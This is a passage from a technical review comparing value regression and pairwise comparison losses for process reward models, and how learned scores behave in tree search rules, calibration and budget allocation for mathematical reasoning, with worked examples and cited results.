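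A further test shows that comparison training can do worse than value regression even when siblings vary a lot, if little of that variation affects their value. With the sampling probability fixed at 0.02 and no context term, the researchers changed which feature of the action determined its value. When that feature varied freely among siblings, both methods had a regret of 0.0003. When the value depended at least partly on the face, value regression did better. In the most extreme case, differences between siblings accounted for only 8% of the variation in true value. The equivalent in mathematics would be a policy that often rewords the same step but rarely proposes a different approach.

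### Choosing the loss by cross-validation

A researcher usually doesn't know how large the context term is or how informative the sibling comparisons are. Lee and colleagues therefore let the data choose a mixture of the two losses,

(1 − α) · value loss + α · difference loss

where α ranges from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. They choose α as follows:

1. They divide the 200 contexts into five groups of 40, keeping all the actions from a context in the same group.
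2. For each α, they train on four groups and measure the difference loss on the fifth, and they repeat this until each group has been the test group once.
3. They pick the α with the lowest average test loss and train again on all the data.

The test loss is measured on differences even when α favours value regression, because the context term would distort a test on the values. Each context stays in one group, so no model is tested on siblings of its training examples.

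Whenever the policy sampled both faces, the resulting model's regret was close to that of the better method, even though the procedure had no information about which condition applied. The procedure did worse when the policy never sampled the rarer face, because the test data then contained no comparison that could reveal the problem. SVPO also combined regression with comparisons, but gave them equal weight. Choosing the weights in such a system by cross-validation would take little compute, though a low test loss on sibling pairs would not show how well the model compares distant branches.

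### Choosing among sampled responses

Lee and colleagues also tested the two methods on language model text. They took 1,000 prompts from seven collections covering conversation, mathematics, programming and summaries, and had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model write 1,000 responses to each. Three existing reward models supplied the numerical labels. The scorers were linear functions of the 3,072 numbers that represented each response in the Llama model's last layer.

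Both methods trained on the same responses to 800 prompts, with between 2 and 512 labelled responses per prompt. Each scorer then picked the best of 1,000 responses to each of the other 200 prompts. The researchers repeated this with five random splits of the prompts.

With 64 or more labelled responses per prompt, difference regression had significantly lower regret under all three reward models. With 512, it reduced regret by 9.7% and 13.0% under two versions of the Skywork reward model and by 24.0% under ArmoRM. With fewer than 64, it had no consistent advantage, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the better loss depends on how many labelled responses each prompt has.

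This is good evidence that the loss matters with real text, since both methods used the same prompts, responses and representation. But search trees rarely contain 64 labelled siblings at a node. When generating training data, rStar-Math sampled eight candidates per step and *MASPRM* sampled three. The scorers were also linear and the language model's representation was fixed, so they could not learn new features to account for differences between prompts. The disadvantage of value regression might be smaller when the whole network is trained.

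The source of the labels could also matter. The Skywork models were trained on preference data, which doesn't determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt, so their labels may contain a large term that depends only on the prompt. Success rates from rollouts mean the same thing on every problem, so their variation between problems may be easier for a model to learn.

### A tree search with matched training examples

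The last experiment returns to tree search and corrects the main weakness of rStar-Math's ablation. Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 problems from two American mathematics competitions, AMC 12 and AIME, and ran eight rollouts on each to estimate Q-values. They paired preferred and rejected steps as rStar-Math did, then trained the regression model only on the steps in those pairs. In the earlier algebra example, both models would learn from steps A, C, E and F but not from B or D.

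The comparison model used the Bradley-Terry loss here, so it learned only from the order of the steps, while the regression model learned from their Q-values. Both used the same fixed representation from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with either a linear scorer or a small network on top. Each guided a Monte Carlo tree search on 100 test problems, with two iterations per problem and four candidates at each expansion.

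| Scorer | Regression | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 15% | 16% |
| Small network | 10% | 13% |

The two losses differed by one problem for the linear models and three for the small networks, with a single run of the search for each model. Even if the small network trained on comparisons solved every problem that the one trained by regression did and three more, a lead at least this large would arise by chance one time in eight between equally good models. That probability would be higher if each network also solved some problems that the other missed. The type of scorer made at least as much difference as the loss, since the linear models solved three to five more problems than the small networks.

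The search also ran for only two iterations, so it had little opportunity to return to a branch after a poor first choice. The test is therefore weak evidence of how either kind of score would perform in a longer search. Still, the test's training data are the best matched of any tree-search comparison described so far, and a larger version, with several training runs and a few thousand test problems, could detect a difference of two or three points.

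## Using a learned ranking inside a search rule

A model can put every pair of steps in the right order and still guide a search badly, because many search rules use the size of the scores as well as their order. UCT adds each score to an exploration bonus, so its choices depend on the scale of the scores. Suppose a node has 15 visits and two children. The first child has an average score of 2.0 over 10 visits, and the second has 1.6 over 5. With an exploration constant of 1, their bonuses are 0.52 and 0.74, so the search picks the first child by 2.52 to 2.34. Dividing both scores by ten leaves the ranking the same, but the search then picks the second child by 0.90 to 0.72.

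The second child's bonus is 0.22 larger, so the search picks the first child only if its score is more than 0.22 higher. Adding 5 to both scores leaves the first child's lead at 0.4, so the choice stays the same. A monotone distortion, which stretches the scale unevenly but keeps the order, can change the choice just as rescaling can. For example, the logistic function turns 2.0 and 1.6 into 0.88 and 0.83, which cuts the lead to 0.05, so the search picks the second child.

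None of these changes affects a program that takes the highest-scoring sibling. Sun and colleagues make the same point about choosing the best of several responses, where a reward model only needs to be correct up to a monotone transformation. The table shows which decisions can change when every learned score undergoes the same transformation.

| Decision | Adding a constant | Rescaling | Monotone distortion |
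|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best sibling | No | No | No |
| Keep or expand the best nodes in the tree | No | No | No |
| UCT on averaged scores | No | Yes | Yes |
| UCT on scores averaged with outcomes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Softmax over nodes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stop at a fixed score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop when the expected improvement is too small | No | Yes | Yes |
| Divide a budget by predicted success | Yes | Yes | Yes |

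The Bradley-Terry loss partly fixes the scale of the scores. As *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) explains, the model assumes a logistic distribution with a scale of 1, so a gap of 1.6 between two scores always means odds of about five to one that the higher-scored item wins a comparison in the training data. These odds match the odds of success only if the labels come from individual rollouts.

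### Averages, softmax and stopping

Backup averages the scores below a node, and an average depends on the distances between scores. Suppose one branch has leaves that score 3 and −1, and another has two leaves that each score 0.8. The first branch has the higher average, 1.0 against 0.8. If the logistic function is applied to each score before averaging, the averages become 0.61 and 0.69, so the second branch leads even though the order of the leaves is the same.

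Averaging learned scores with real outcomes makes the scores' zero point matter too. Suppose one sibling has a learned score of 0.5 and one failed rollout, worth −1, for an average of −0.25. Another has a learned score of 0.3, two successes and a failure, for an average of 0.33. Adding 3 to both learned scores changes the averages to 1.25 and 1.08, which puts the first sibling ahead even though its only rollout failed. Multiplying the original learned scores by ten also puts it ahead.

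Adding the same constant to every score leaves softmax selection probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels, but rescaling the scores can change them greatly. In the proof search of Li, Tian and Wang, a root that scores 0 has a 74% chance of selection when the alternatives are failed proofs that score −2 and −1.5. Dividing all three scores by ten lowers this chance to 37%, and multiplying them by ten makes the root practically certain to be selected.

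A rule that stops the search at a fixed score, such as 0.9, depends on both the zero point and the scale of the scores. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tests a rule that depends only on the scale. It samples another candidate step only if the expected improvement on the best score so far exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.05, the best score is 0.6, and the next candidate is equally likely to score 0.5 or 0.8. The expected improvement is 0.1, so the program samples again. If all the scores were a tenth as large, the expected improvement would be 0.01 and the program would stop. On 23 sets of mathematics problems, two versions of this rule averaged 70.5% and 71.4%, no better than the 71.6% from always sampling six candidates.

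Even best-of-n can depend on magnitudes if it combines the scores of several steps. Adding a positive constant to every step score favours longer solutions when the program sums the scores, but not when it uses only the last or lowest score. In the same study, choosing the solution with the highest sum solved 67.6% of problems, compared with 72.7% when using the last score and 72.2% when using the lowest.

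### Comparing nodes under different parents

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that scores that fit a set of comparisons exactly are unique up to an added constant. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) fixes this constant by requiring all the scores to sum to zero. But training only on siblings creates a further problem, because each group of siblings forms a separate set of comparisons and the loss allows a different constant for each group.

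Suppose the steps that follow A score 0.5 and −0.5, and those that follow B score 3.0 and 1.0. A beam search that keeps two partial solutions keeps both of B's. Subtracting 3 from both of B's scores leaves the training loss unchanged, but the search then keeps one partial solution from each parent. In practice, one network scores every step, which limits how freely the constant added to each parent's scores can vary. However, the loss does not train the network to get these constants right.

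Pointwise training should in principle make scores comparable across branches, but these comparisons can also be unreliable. Cinquin and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter process model that Zhang and colleagues had trained pointwise at Alibaba. Choosing the best of six siblings at each step solved 71.6% of problems, while greedy best-first search, which compares nodes from the whole tree, solved 46.0%. Favouring deeper nodes raised the best-first result only to 48.1%. The experiment doesn't isolate the cause, but the search may have kept returning to short partial solutions because they had had few chances to go wrong.

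### Remedies in training and in the search rule

The most direct remedy for the cross-branch problem is to train on pairs from different branches. In Sharony and colleagues' program-repair experiment, this led to a fix sooner than training on sibling pairs did. But it may not be enough by itself. SVPO's training pairs included some steps from other branches, yet its comparison-only model still did worse when the search kept three partial solutions instead of one.

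Adding a regression loss to the ranking loss gives the scores a zero point and a scale, and this approach has the best evidence from guided search. In SVPO's wider search, training with both losses gave higher accuracy than training with either alone. The weight of each loss can be set by cross-validation.

A margin based on the difference in Q-values addresses only the scale. For steps A and B in the algebra example, it would require a gap of at least 0.375. Lee and colleagues' difference regression also penalises a gap that is too wide. Neither method determines the constant under each parent. The evidence for margins is indirect because Li and Li used a fixed margin and tested it mainly with best-of-n. They found that a moderate margin helped but a much larger one worked less well.

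Bounding the scores, as rStar-Math does with tanh, keeps an extreme score from overwhelming the exploration bonus. The bounded scores still aren't probabilities, and high scores end up close together. For example, tanh maps raw scores of 3 and 4 to 0.995 and 0.999, so the bonus usually determines which option the search picks. No experiment described so far isolates the effect of bounding.

A program can also adjust the exploration constant to the scores automatically, whereas Ahn and colleagues retuned it for each of their robot planners. In *Investigating Scale Independent UCT Exploration Factor Strategies*, Schmöcker, Schnell and Dockhorn (2025) recommend setting the constant to twice the standard deviation of all the Q-values in the tree. If the tree held only the two children in the UCT example, the constant would be 0.4 with the original scores and 0.04 after dividing them by ten, and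 the search would pick the first child both times.

This rule outperformed the alternatives across board games and single-player planning problems, although most of the differences were small. It cancels any constant added to the scores and any rescaling of them, but not other monotone distortions. The tests used the games' own rewards rather than learned scores. With learned scores, there is a further risk that a model that can't distinguish between nodes will give them all nearly equal scores, and the rule will give these tiny differences as much weight as informative ones.

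### Calibration and the search budget

A program that divides its budget between problems needs actual probabilities. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the number of solutions needed for a probability T of at least one correct answer is

n = ln(1 − T) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up. For T = 0.99, a problem with p = 0.75 needs 4 solutions and one with p = 0.375 needs 10. Suppose a model ranks the two problems correctly but its raw scores are both too high by 1. The logistic function then gives 0.89 and 0.62, and the program samples only 3 and 5 solutions. The harder problem has a 90% chance of at least one correct answer instead of 99%.

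Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) tested this use of process reward models in *Know What You Don't Know*. They first measured calibration, or how closely the predictions match observed success rates, by comparing the model's score for each partial solution with the result of eight rollouts. One of their four measures, expected calibration error, groups similar predictions and averages the gap between each group's mean prediction and its actual success rate. They then fine-tuned the model to predict several quantiles of the success rate, so that a program could use a cautious estimate. The table shows the expected calibration error of Zhang and colleagues' process model before and after fine-tuning, for three policies.

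| Policy | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, 7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

A pointwise model can be badly calibrated, usually because it is too optimistic, and its calibration is worst on hard problems unlike its training data. The very low final figure for Llama is little evidence of good calibration, since that policy solved only 0.4% of AIME problems and any prediction near zero would be accurate.

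The process model is likely to be optimistic because it doesn't take the policy as an input, so it can't predict that a weak policy will fail where a strong one succeeds. Hard labels add to the optimism, because a single successful rollout is enough to mark a step as correct. Park and colleagues avoid both problems by fine-tuning on soft labels from rollouts of the policy in question.

Because the uncalibrated scores were too optimistic, the budget rule allowed an average of only about one solution per problem on MATH500 for every policy, out of a maximum of 64. The 7B Qwen model then solved 79.9% of the problems, the same as with a single attempt. It solved 85.4% when it always used 64 solutions, and 83.7% with about 15 solutions per problem when the rule used calibrated scores. On AIME, the calibrated rule used between 91% and 100% of the maximum, so it saved little sampling.

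Some pointwise scores can be used without calibration. With Math-Shepherd's process model and the same Qwen policy, the uncalibrated rule reached 84.4% accuracy using 5.5 solutions per problem, compared with 84.6% using 64. Calibration lowered accuracy to 83.5% and used more solutions. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) also found an error of only 0.035 for this model and policy on MATH500, but the error on AIME was 0.453. The good result may be partly a coincidence, with generous hard labels offsetting the weakness of the completer that produced them.

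Ma and colleagues calibrated scores with optimal transport, which learns to map the distribution of a model's scores onto the distribution of observed success rates. On AIME, this reduced the error of Zhang and colleagues' model by an average of 52% but increased Math-Shepherd's by 48%. They conclude that calibration can't fix a model whose ranking is unreliable. The two papers report different errors for the same uncalibrated model, such as 0.355 and 0.564 on AIME with the 7B Qwen policy, so errors can be safely compared only within each paper.

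Neither paper calibrates a model trained on comparisons. The simplest method would fit a single curve, σ(a·f + b), to observed outcomes, where f is the raw score and a and b are learned constants. This can correct a shift and scale shared by all scores without changing the ranking. It can't correct an offset that differs between parents, which requires a method that also uses the content of the partial solution. Park and colleagues' method uses that content, and it worked better than rescaling or other fixed corrections, especially on AIME.

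Calibration also needs the numerical labels that comparisons were meant to avoid. Park and colleagues used 500 problems, with eight solutions per problem and eight rollouts from every step. If the solutions averaged ten steps, this would take 320,000 rollouts.

### How search exploits errors

Even a model that is calibrated on average can overestimate the steps a search selects. Suppose eight candidates each have a true success rate of 0.5, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the eight scores averages 0.64, and with 32 candidates it averages 0.71. This effect is called the winner's curse. Training on comparisons doesn't prevent it, because errors in a ranking can also move the wrong steps to the top.

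Segan, Pysher and colleagues (2026), in *Searching Beyond the Data*, measured the effect in *Heroes of the Storm*, a video game in which two teams take turns choosing heroes before a match. They trained a model to predict the winner from 1.94 million of these drafts and used it in a Monte Carlo tree search. The search moved well away from ordinary play. In 63% of its teams, at least one combination of three heroes had appeared fewer than 25 times in the training data, compared with 5% of human teams.

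Surprisingly, the model was no less accurate on rare human teams than on common ones. It erred mainly through a winner's curse, overvaluing the 10% of human teams whose hero combinations it rated highest by about 1.45 percentage points. In simulated versions of the game, where the researchers knew every team's true value, replacing the model's estimates with the true values improved the search by 1.6 points. Forbidding rare combinations worsened the search by more than that, between 2.2 and 2.7 points in most settings.

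A version of the model that made overly extreme predictions did more damage. The researchers had computed its input statistics partly from the games it was learning to predict. Searching with this version raised its predicted chance of winning, while independent models' estimates of that chance fell.

In mathematics, a single wrong choice can do more harm because it may leave no route to the answer. In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyse how often a dead end gets the highest score. Suppose one candidate can still lead to the answer, and its score is on average two standard deviations of the noise above that of any dead end. It loses to a single dead end 8% of the time, but when there are 15, at least one outscores it about 41% of the time. A greedy search can't recover from such a mistake, so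 even a 5% risk per step adds up to a 40% risk over ten steps.

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with independent sampling by the share of problems for which at least one solution was correct. This measure favours independent sampling, because it doesn't require the program to identify the correct solution. On the hardest MATH problems, beam search guided by a pointwise value model beat independent sampling by 7.0 percentage points when each method produced one solution per problem, but fell 23.9 points behind when each produced 32. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, the policy had generated a step that could lead to the answer, but the value model ranked it too low to keep.

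Tree search brought no gain when Cinquin and colleagues required a final choice of answer. Monte Carlo tree search solved 71.2% of problems and best-of-8 solved 72.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, but tree search generated many more tokens. The correlation between a partial solution's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of the solution but 0.37 ten steps earlier. *Don't Get Lost in the Trees* (2025) attributes unstable scores partly to training on too few rollouts per step.

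One response is to search less aggressively. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which best-of-n gets worse as n grows, and proposes a way to tune how strongly selection relies on the scores. Joo and Klabjan instead change which partial solutions a beam search keeps. Their rule maximises

Σᵢ sᵢ − B · √(Σᵢ Σⱼ kᵢⱼ)

where the sums run over the partial solutions that the search keeps, sᵢ is a score, and kᵢⱼ measures similarity, from 1 for identical partial solutions to near 0 for very different ones. Two near-copies incur a penalty of 2B and two unrelated solutions about 1.4B. Keeping different solutions limits the damage because the model is likely to make the same mistake on similar ones.

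With 64 solutions per problem, this rule raised accuracy on MATH500 from 66.4% to 70.2% with one small policy and from 76.6% to 78.8% with another. Best-of-64 reached 65.8% and 76.8% with the same policies. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores, accuracy on 100 problems fell by 12.7% in relative terms with ordinary beam search and by 1.4% with this rule.

The rule should also suit a model trained on comparisons. It sets B from how much the step scores vary within a solution, so B scales with the scores. Multiplying every score by the same factor, or adding the same constant to each, therefore doesn't change which partial solutions the search keeps. However, Joo and Klabjan tested the rule with only one process model, and adding a different constant to the scores under each parent would still distort that choice.
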